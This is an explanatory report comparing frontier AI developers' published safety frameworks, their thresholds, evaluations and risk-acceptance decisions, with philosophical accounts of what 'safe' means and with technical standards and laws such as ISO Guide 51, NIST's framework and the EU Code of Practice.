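# What frontier AI developers mean by "safe": published safety frameworks compared with laws, technical standards and the philosophy of safety

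## Which documents say when a frontier AI model is safe enough?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the group also includes Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. All eight have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid. Other company policies cover wrong answers, rude answers and most other everyday failings of chatbots. In its framework, each developer commits to what it will do before it trains a dangerous model further, lets its own staff use it or releases it to the public.

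### How the frameworks arose

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023. In the introduction to its first framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was becoming more careful as its systems came closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to write one. Four more companies joined the promise later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. California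 law now requires large frontier developers to have one, and the European Union has its own rules.

Companies started writing these documents before they had any model that needed them, to plan for models that would no longer be safe simply because their abilities were limited. Early models were safe to release because they could not do very much. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI admits that its confidence had until then rested on its models' limitations, and that it expected systems "soon" that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

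### The documents and their versions

Developers revise these documents often, so any comparison has to specify which versions it uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, is the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic (2026) keeps the earlier versions on a public page. Five of the nine date from 2026, including a complete rewrite in February that changed what the company promises to do regardless of what its rivals do.

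OpenAI has two documents, and the one to compare is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy, dated April 2025. The other, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was in the works. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had raised the company's concern: the security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's highest threshold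 for cyberattack. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model by the Preparedness Framework and pointed readers to the April 2025 version. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explained that OpenAI was also working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before a frontier training run continues.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has three predecessors, which the company lists on its website. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company presented in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), replaces an earlier Frontier AI Framework. For xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, this report uses METR's survey, which describes their frameworks as of December 2025. Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's second document.

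| Developer | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 8, 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | in METR's survey, December 2025 |
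| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | in METR's survey, December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | in METR's survey, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | in METR's survey, December 2025 |

METR compared twelve frameworks on nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Nine, all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which is worrying because every later step depends on the tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions METR used,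 so the counts may have changed slightly.

### The procedure they share

Google DeepMind outlines the process most clearly, dividing it into risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and a "risk acceptance determination". Other developers use different names and some combine steps, but the sequence is much the same. With a model that has learned a lot of biology, for example, the worry is that a novice with a basic technical education and no experience with pathogens could use it to make a biological weapon.

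The developer begins by writing down how the harm would come about, which is called threat modelling. Meta holds workshops with experts, who start from a catastrophic outcome and look for scenarios that could produce it. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it passes five tests. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that the same people could not cause it with the tools of about 2021. It must also happen at once or be impossible to remedy. The danger of a novice obtaining a working pathogen fits these tests well.

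A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or do more analysis. Thresholds for this case depend on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person over a stated baseline of other tools. OpenAI's High threshold applies if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold applies if a system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, provided the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's applies if uplift to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm (harm weighted by its probability) "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI. Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold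 for attacks that would be significant but not severe. Microsoft, as METR quotes it, grades models from low to critical, and gives the top grade to a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" to a low-skilled actor developing and delivering a known weapon.

To find out whether the model has reached the threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. These tests assess inherent risk, the risk the model would pose without safeguards, so testing a model that refuses every dangerous question would reveal little. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Its biological questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include practical matters such as laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI runs automated tests first and sets in advance the score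 on each that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower work can follow: attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and tests by outside evaluators. METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how much access to the model helped novices, and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

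At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group forms a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, not just test scores. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. OpenAI judged that, without safeguards, its deep research system, which writes long reports from online sources, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" (quoted by METR).

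If the biology model does not reach the threshold, the procedure can end here, with no further argument about safeguards. Google DeepMind considers such a model acceptable for further development and release because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe scenario.

If the model does cross the line, the developer has to add safeguards, meaning any measures that lower risk (Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly write "mitigations"). OpenAI describes several claims that safeguards against a malicious user could support. The novice may be unable to get help because the model has been trained to refuse and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Or the model may help, but monitoring stops the user before the harm grows too large. Or the company may give access only to people it has reason to trust. For this threat, Anthropic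 uses classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds. The level for the biological threshold is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

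Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. To assess it, OpenAI compiles a report that lists the ways the harm could still happen, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards held up in tests, how many people will get the model, what similar models from other companies already offer, and how often anyone has tried such misuse before. For a model past one of its critical thresholds, it also wants a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk has come down far enough. For the biology model, such an assessment might depend on how much effort a jailbreak takes and whether the monitors would detect a novice who returns day after day with questions about the same organism.

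At OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the people who accept a model's risks work for the company that built it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, then makes the decision, including on "accepting any residual risks". A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. For a model at OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, the company's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides on release. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. Anthropic has moved furthest from judging each model separately. Every three to six months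 it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models, with separate analyses in between when a new model is significantly more capable. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

### The words of the verdict

Developers seldom define "safe". Google DeepMind's glossary explains more than twenty terms, including "safety case", but not "safe" or "acceptable". OpenAI quantifies severe harm but not the level of risk it would accept. METR writes that safety frameworks in general are meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level", without saying what level is acceptable. Whether a model counts as safe enough depends on phrases like this, which vary by company.

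To clear the biology model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have to find that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company promised "stronger requirements" for what those words mean in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under its governance framework, OpenAI would ask whether residual risk falls "within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". Google DeepMind would have to conclude that any likelihood of harm the release adds is at "an acceptable level" and that the safeguards are "proportionate". Meta would go ahead once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" in the passage that METR quotes.

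Anthropic's criterion is the most elaborate. It wants catastrophic risks to stay "reliably low" across the industry. For a model like this one, it recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

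## What can "safe" mean?

Engineers applied phrases like "acceptable level" and "sufficiently minimize" to bridges, aircraft and power stations long before AI companies existed. Since the 1970s, contributors to a small literature have debated what people claim when they use such phrases. They disagree on many points, including whether the idea of safety is coherent. A developer that calls a model safe enough takes a position in these disputes, even if unintentionally.

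### Absolute and relative safety

"Safe" can be meant in an absolute or a relative sense. In the absolute sense, a thing is safe from some harm only if there is no chance of that harm, so almost nothing is safe. In the relative sense, a thing is safe once the risk is low enough. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is safe. A pedant may say it isn't because any car can crash, while a mechanic may say it is because the brakes are good and it did well in crash tests. Lawyers and engineers mostly use the relative sense. The US Supreme Court has written that safe "is not the equivalent of 'risk free'", and the definitions of ISO, the international standards body, are relative too.

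Some definitions of safety as a goal still use the absolute sense. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in computer-controlled systems, defined safety in 1995 as "freedom from accidents or losses" (quoted in Ladkin 1998). She defined an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Leveson treats this level as a stipulation that engineering cannot supply, so someone has to choose it. If it were set at thousands of casualties, where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins, a system could still count as perfectly safe after an attack that killed three hundred people.

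Having no accidents is also different from having no chance of one. A drunk driver may get home without an accident, but few people would call the drive safe. Engineers can't inspect a system for future accidents, so they look for hazards, which Leveson defines as states of a system that will lead to an accident if conditions outside the system are bad enough. An aircraft flying lower than the surrounding mountains is in such a state. Removing every hazard may not prevent every accident.

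Ladkin shows that this does not follow. The counterexample is a toy world of three parts, each of which moves through positions 1, 2 and 3, one step at a time and never backwards. The first two parts make up the system, and the third is its environment. An accident occurs when the parts are at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. When both parts of the system are at 1 and the environment is at 3, the next step is equally likely to move the first part, which rules out an accident for good, or the second, which causes one. An accident is therefore not inevitable even with the environment at its worst, so by Leveson's definition there is no hazard. Ladkin's probabilities imply that about four in five of this system's accidents happen this way, with no hazard beforehand. A better definition of "hazard" might fix this. But a developer that lists the ways harm could occur and blocks each one has the same kind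 of problem, because the list may leave out the way the harm actually occurs.

Because the absolute sense is so demanding, most of the philosophical work concerns the relative one. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk in Stockholm, wrote several of the main texts. His *How to define* (2006), a tutorial on constructing definitions, uses safety as a worked example and recommends starting with the comparison "X is at least as safe as Y". The other comparisons can be derived from this one. X is safer than Y if the comparison holds in that direction but not in reverse, and the two are equally safe if it holds both ways. "Safe" comes last, as a limit that someone sets at a point on the scale, much as "rich" marks a point on the scale from destitute to very rich. Hansson observes that people can agree fairly easily on what makes one ski lift safer than another, but find it much harder to say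 at what point a ski lift is safe.

The safety frameworks fit this description rather well. Developers write at length about what makes a model safer, such as stronger refusals, better-protected weights and more thorough tests, but they rely on words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate" to define how safe is safe enough.

### Who sets the limit, and what they know

William Lowrance gave a well-known definition in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came from a study for the US National Academy of Sciences: a thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable. *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial about the book in Physics Today, explained that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Once they have made the risks known, "the public or its representatives" must decide whether those risks are acceptable, and therefore whether the thing is safe.

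Separating the estimate of a risk from the decision to accept it explains how two countries can agree on the figures about nuclear power and still disagree about whether it is safe. It also makes it harder for an expert to present a preference as a finding. At the big AI developers, though, both steps happen inside the company, where staff estimate the risk and executives then accept it.

A more basic objection to Lowrance's definition is that whether people should accept a risk depends on what they get in return, what else they could do and whether anyone asked them, while safety seems to depend on the harm and how likely it is. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in five, but nobody would call the operation safe. A regulator might refuse a new food colouring with a minute risk because nobody needs it, without thinking it unsafe. So Lowrance's definition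 goes wrong where the benefits are large, and AI developers expect very large benefits. If the judges ignored the benefits and looked only at the risk, as a defender of Lowrance might propose, they would need another standard for how much risk is too much, and the definition does not supply one.

Lowrance also makes safety depend on somebody's judgement, but people can feel safe on thin ice. Objective safety depends on how thick the ice is, whatever anyone believes, while subjective safety depends on how confident the skater is. Developers presumably want the objective kind. But Niklas Möller, a philosopher who worked with Hansson in Stockholm, argues in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that, strictly speaking, nobody can have an objective concept of safety, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate and so involves some lack of knowledge. He proposes an intersubjective concept instead, in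 which the standard is roughly the best judgement that the people who know most about the subject can reach together.

Safety could be objective even if we can only estimate it, just as a large lake holds a definite number of fish even if nobody can do better than estimate it. Möller's point is more convincing when applied to verdicts. A verdict of "safe" rests on what certain people knew at a certain time, so it is always fair to ask who they were and what they had looked at. If many independent experts agree, their judgement may be about as good as the truth for practical purposes. Such agreement is less reassuring for a new AI model, since most of the people who know it well work for the company that made it.

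### When the same risk is not the same safety

The fullest analysis of the concept comes from Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson, in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Their target is the common assumption that safety is just the opposite of risk, so that less of the one means more of the other. Risk analysts usually give "risk" a technical meaning, the expected value of harm. They multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

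risk = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where each h is a possible harm and each p is the probability of that harm.

Both ingredients belong in the concept of safety, but neither is as simple as the formula suggests. The harm has to be serious. Losing a lottery is unwelcome, but nobody would call it a safety matter unless the lottery was a game of Russian roulette. To add up different harms, an analyst has to decide, for example, how many broken legs are as bad as one death. There is no obvious answer, so many analysts count only the deaths.

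Other things being equal, a more likely accident makes a system less safe. Multiplying probability by harm works well when events are frequent. If analysts expect 400,000 people in a country to die of heart attacks in a year, roughly that many will. This method is more doubtful for rare and enormous harms. In Möller's example, one medicine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, while another has an even chance of killing thirty people or none. The expected number of deaths is ten for the first medicine and fifteen for the second, so by this formula the first is less risky. Someone who has to choose only once, and cannot average the result over many choices, may well think the second is safer.

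Möller, Hansson and Peterson add epistemic uncertainty to these, meaning uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about the probabilities themselves. Suppose analysts put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 a year for each of two power station designs, Old and New, and expect the same number of deaths if one happens. The accident figure for Old comes from decades of operation at many sites, while the figure for New comes from computer models and component tests, because nobody has run a station of that design for long. The formula gives both designs the same risk. But they don't seem equally safe, and if they aren't, safety must involve something that the formula leaves out.

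Putting numbers on the doubt shows where this argument could go wrong. Suppose experts think there is a 99% chance that New will never fail and a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would give it a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. The chance of an accident next year is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, the same as for Old. Someone who lives next door for only that year has no reason to prefer either design. Over a longer period the designs differ, because an accident would hardly change the estimate for Old but would prove that New has the flaw, raising its chance of an accident the following year to 1 in 100. A country that built a thousand plants of either design should expect an average of one accident every ten years, but with New that average includes a 1% chance of about ten accidents every year.

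All of this is still probability, though, because experts who can put the chance of a hidden flaw at 1% can include that number in their calculation. Möller, Hansson and Peterson's argument depends on a harder case, in which the experts cannot say whether the chance is 1% or 20%, or what sort of flaw it would be. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is then a best guess with little evidence to support it.

Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that engineers almost always make decisions without knowing the probabilities of the outcomes. In decisions about new technology, they are more like a person choosing between two dinner parties, who may not even know what could happen at either. Analysts who treat these decisions like roulette, where the probabilities are known, have chosen to simplify.

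Hansson's best example starts with the *Titanic*, whose builders divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. They believed it could not sink, and they fitted lifeboats for only about half of the people on board. Hansson then considers a new ship that really does seem unsinkable. The calculated probability of sinking is tiny, and the analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. That money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still put the lifeboats in, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result may be a disaster.

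A sceptic could explain the lifeboats without adding anything to the concept of safety. Engineers know that unlikely events can still happen and that people make mistakes in calculation and construction, so they allow for both when many lives are at stake. Many engineers would probably describe their work this way. But a possible mistake in the calculations is what Hansson means by uncertainty, and the sceptic has to say how probable it is. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. A second calculation might help, but it could also contain a mistake.

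Möller, Hansson and Peterson also consider control as a possible ingredient of safety and reject it. People tend to feel safer when they are in charge, and most passengers would rather fly in a plane whose autopilot the crew can switch off. But a nuclear plant that depends on frequent decisions by badly trained staff is less safe than one that runs almost by itself, even though its staff have more control. Better training might not fix this, since even excellent operators cannot make adjustments as fast as an automatic system. Control affects safety by changing how likely or serious accidents are, which the analysis already covers. The same reasoning applies to human oversight of AI systems, so a person who approves each action of an AI agent adds to safety only if that person would catch the harmful ones.

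### If risk already includes uncertainty

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied in 2009 that this argument works only against a narrow definition of risk. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, safety is more than the absence of risk. But an analyst can define risk to include uncertainty about what will happen. New is then a riskier power station than Old because people know less about it, and safety is the opposite of risk.

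Aven seems to be right about what the words mean, and the other side can agree without giving up much of its position. Möller has since written that the antonym view is more plausible if "risk" has a broader meaning. On either view, the owners of New cannot show that it is as safe as Old by citing the estimate alone.

Whether uncertainty is anything more than probability is still disputed. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the ideal of Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational person gives every statement about the world a definite probability. For a strict Bayesian, experts who cannot choose between 1% and 20% have not finished thinking. Once they settle on a number, they can put it into the formula, and "risk that includes uncertainty" is then the narrow kind of risk with more careful numbers. Aven had taken a similar line in a 2003 book, treating probability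 as the only way to express uncertainty. If the broad definition means only this, it leaves out what Möller, Hansson and Peterson wanted to add.

Those who think a single probability doesn't capture all the uncertainty need another way to express the rest. One proposal is to give a range, such as "between 5% and 20%", without saying where in it the truth lies. Another is to attach a weight to each possible probability to show how reliable it is. No proposal has won general agreement. It is also unclear how to weigh uncertainty against probability. Möller imagines a walker in the jungle who comes to an old wooden bridge. Villagers say that bridges of this type break less than once in ten thousand crossings. At another bridge, a team of scientists has carefully inspected the structure and estimates the chance at one in five thousand. By these estimates, the inspected bridge is about twice as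 likely to break. Many people would still rather cross it, and Möller thinks this is not unreasonable. Nobody has a formula for how much worse the scientists' figure would have to be before the villagers' bridge was the better choice.

The dispute affects how to read a safety framework. A developer that reports low residual risk may mean that its best estimate of the risk is low, or it may be making the much stronger claim that the risk stays low after allowing for everything its testers did not think of.

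### Are there values in the measurement?

Hardly anyone denies that accepting a risk involves a value judgement. The usual procedure is for scientists to assess the size of the risk without reference to values, and for managers or politicians then to decide what to do about it. Möller argues that values already enter in the scientists' assessment. If so, no measure that uses only the kinds of facts science records can capture what "risk" and "safety" mean.

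One reason is uncertainty. There is no agreed way to measure it, so the analyst has to choose a method and decide how cautious to be. Scientists normally take care not to report effects that don't exist, but a safety analyst has more reason to worry about missing a real effect.

Möller gives another reason, based on how risk is distributed. Some countries put steel cables along roads to stop cars from leaving the carriageway. The cables save lives overall, but they can be deadly for motorcyclists, who would often do better to slide off the road. When Möller wrote about this in 2013, Norway had banned the cables and Sweden was installing more. A motorcyclist may not accept that fewer total deaths make the road safer.

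The meaning of "safe" also depends on which harms count. If many single-car crashes are suicides, someone comparing the safety of driving and flying between two cities would probably leave them out, although the physical damage is the same as in an accident. OpenAI similarly excludes harms that the same people could have caused with the tools available in about 2021. No test of a model could show that this exclusion is right.

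Möller concludes that "safe" is what philosophers call a thick concept, like "brave" or "cruel", which describes something and evaluates it at the same time. By contrast, anyone can calculate body mass index from height and weight before deciding which values are unhealthy. According to Möller, the description and evaluation in "safe" cannot be separated this way, because someone with no grasp of the evaluation would not know which things to call safe.

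A defender of purely scientific risk assessment can answer some of this. All science involves choices about things like simplicity and reliability, but people do not usually say that physics is full of moral judgements. The road example also looks less puzzling once people specify whose safety they mean. The cables make the road safer for people in cars and more dangerous for people on motorcycles. Both claims are factual, and values come in only when someone wants a single figure for everybody. Similarly, a statistician can publish the number of deaths with and without suicides and let readers choose. A regulator could even settle all such questions in advance, and then anyone could do the measuring.

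These replies show that a group can agree on a measure and then apply it without arguing about values each time. But the regulator had to choose the measure, and could have chosen differently, so the replies do not show that it is free of values. This part of Möller's argument seems secure. It is less clear whether separating the facts from the values is impossible in principle. That depends on a wider, unsettled debate about thick concepts, in which most participants now side with Möller. Möller adds that a concept with values in it need not be subjective. There can be a right answer about whether it is safe to climb K2, even if working it out takes more than physics.

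### Is the idea of safety consistent?

In 2012 Hansson made a more radical criticism, arguing that safety is internally inconsistent, so no definition could satisfy everything the concept requires. *How to define* had already listed inconsistent concepts among those that are especially hard to define, along with vague, value-laden and controversial ones.

The requirements people place on the word "safe" can conflict. Most people would agree that a safe bridge is one that will not collapse under them, and that many bridges are safe. If pressed, they would also agree that any bridge might collapse. These three beliefs are hard to reconcile, at least if "will not" means that there is no chance of it. People also think of safety as a property of the bridge, so that only work on the bridge could change it. But if knowledge is part of safety, as Möller, Hansson and Peterson hold, then a favourable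 report from an inspector makes the bridge safer even though the bridge itself has not changed.

*Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025), a recent NASA technical memorandum, suggests a way to resolve the first conflict. In its example, John reads expert reviews, studies crash tests, buys a car and says he knows it is safe. His friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that John doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she understands only her own part. They seem to contradict each other, but Chen argues that the standard for "knowing" depends on who is speaking and in what situation. Similarly, a driver can truly call an Indiana highway flat despite its potholes, while in a laboratory that makes precision optics, neither the highway nor a dining table would count as flat. The speaker's situation determines which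 possibilities they have to rule out. John has ruled out the ones that matter to a car buyer, but Jeanine has to rule out more.

Chen writes about the word "know", but "safe" seems to work in much the same way. A walker who says that a bridge is safe means that it will not collapse in any of the ways that walkers need to worry about. A geologist who mentions a once-in-a-millennium earthquake raises a possibility that the walker had properly ignored. Neither has said anything false, but "safe" tells a listener little until the listener knows which possibilities the speaker had in mind. Chen therefore gives regulation an important role, because rules about what to check give a company and its regulator a common basis for knowing that a system is safe.

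Context does not help with the inspector, because the same person can think at the same time that the inspection made the bridge safer and that it left the bridge unchanged. Hansson's tutorial has a better remedy, which is to split the concept. A lawyer who finds "person" confusing can distinguish human persons from legal persons such as companies. Similarly, one can distinguish a bridge that will hold from a bridge that people have good reason to trust. The inspection changed only whether people have good reason to trust the bridge, so the two thoughts no longer contradict each other.

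So the charge of inconsistency seems fair when speakers use "safe" on its own, but much weaker when they say which sense they mean. The practical danger is that they will switch between senses. A company might call its model safe because nothing bad has happened, and then, after something bad does happen, say the model was safe all along because harm was unlikely.

### Four meanings of "safe"

For frontier AI, it is useful to distinguish four meanings of "safe" by what would count as a failure under each.

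| Meaning | What someone claims by it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of harm | The specified harm does not happen | The harm happens, however unlikely it was |
| Bounded probability | The chance of the harm stays below a limit | The chance is above the limit, even if nothing happens |
| Margin under uncertainty | There is a deliberate gap between the point at which the developer acts and the point at which danger is thought to begin | The gap is missing or too small for what the developer does not know, even if nothing happens |
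| Assurance by argument | The developer has shown, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The argument is missing or does not support its conclusion, even if the system is harmless |

"Safe" can mean the absence of harm, as it does for Leveson and for a road authority that sets a goal of zero deaths. It can also have a relative sense, bounded probability, in which the probability of harm must stay below a set limit. A third meaning is margin under uncertainty, which is the reason for Hansson's lifeboats and for building a bridge to carry twice its expected load. A fourth is assurance by argument, which starts from Möller's observation that a verdict on safety depends on what people know. It requires them to set out that knowledge so that somebody else can check it.

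If the developer of the model that novices might use to make a biological weapon releases it with safeguards, and two years pass without an attack, the model has so far been safe in the sense of absence of harm. But those two years provide little evidence about bounded probability. The probability of two years without an attack is 99.98% if the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and still 98% if the chance is an alarming 1 in 100 a year. The developer may also have failed to keep a margin, for example by waiting to add safeguards until tests showed that novices could already succeed with the model's help. And if it never explained why those safeguards were good enough, or left out of its report that testers had broken them, it failed to give assurance.

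Suppose an attack happens in the second year. By the standard of absence of harm, the model was not safe. The attack is also strong evidence about the probability, since an attack within two years is about a hundred times more likely if the annual chance is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 10,000. It is not proof, because unlikely things do happen. The developer may have kept a margin but misjudged where the danger began. Its argument may have been the best anyone could have made with the evidence then available. In that case the developer did not fail at assurance, even though the model was not safe in the sense that matters most to the victims.

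## How do laws and technical standards define acceptable safety?

California law requires large frontier developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Those standards define safety, usually in the relative sense, but most of them leave others to set the acceptable level of risk, and the laws mostly do the same.

### Technical standards

The basic text is *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), usually called Guide 51. It advises the committees of the two main international standards bodies on how to address safety in other standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and tolerable risk as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The first edition (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The change in wording makes little difference,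 because the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

Like Lowrance's definition, this one makes safety depend on what people accept. It leaves the decision to society but doesn't specify who decides on society's behalf. The guide lists four things that can determine the tolerable level of risk: the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands the product must meet, and factors such as cost effectiveness. A committee could use that list to defend either a strict limit or a lax one. The committee should also review the limit when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable.

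Guide 51 also explains the word "safe" less formally, as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". ISO and IEC say the public often misunderstands it as protection from all hazards. This explanation is not equivalent to the formal definition. Möller's medicine that will probably kill nobody but might kill a million people would count as safe on this wording, though society might well not tolerate the risk. The wording also leaves out hazards that nobody has recognised. The formal definition is much better for frontier AI, where people worry most about rare or unforeseen disasters.

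ISO and IEC advise against using "safe" as a label where it adds no information, because readers may take it as a promise that there is no risk. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". An AI developer who followed this advice would describe what a model refuses to do and how reliably it did so in tests, instead of calling the model safe.

Some of the guide's other advice fits AI models less well. Manufacturers must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that they could easily predict. The guide's examples involve elderly people, children and people with disabilities, not someone trying to make a weapon. The guide also ranks safer design above guards and protective devices, because even good guards can fail, and puts instructions to the user last. Keeping dangerous biology out of a model's training data would be a design change. Monitoring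 is a guard, and refusal training may be one too, since people often find ways around it.

Standards for particular technologies use similar definitions. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown equipment, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Its numerical targets specify how reliably a safety system must work once someone has decided how much risk it has to remove. ISO 26262, the equivalent for cars, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Carmakers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The standards committee made part of the judgment about acceptable risk in advance by deciding how strict the precautions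 must be for each combination of ratings.

The IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, defines safety for electrical energy storage without fixing how much risk is tolerable. Its entry *safety* (2023) repeats the definition from Guide 51 and adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

A few definitions of safety are still absolute. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has collected definitions from several countries, including an American one that describes safety as freedom from "those conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness" or damage to property or the environment. The US military's standard on system safety, MIL-STD-882, uses nearly the same words. But it also specifies which officials may accept a remaining risk, with more senior officials for graver risks, so in practice the military too treats safety as relative.

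The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It says a safe AI system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Taken literally, that is very demanding, but the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Instead, NIST asks an organisation to show before release that the remaining risk is within the organisation's own tolerance. NIST also recommends stopping development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, for example when catastrophic risks are present, but it does not explain how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present.

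Standards written specifically for AI have not defined acceptable risk either. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. The Act depends on European standards for the detailed rules on these systems, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and the next month the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, where a code of practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

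### The EU Code of Practice

That code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed rules on acceptable risk that any government has adopted for frontier AI. Independent experts led the drafting, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the law. Companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

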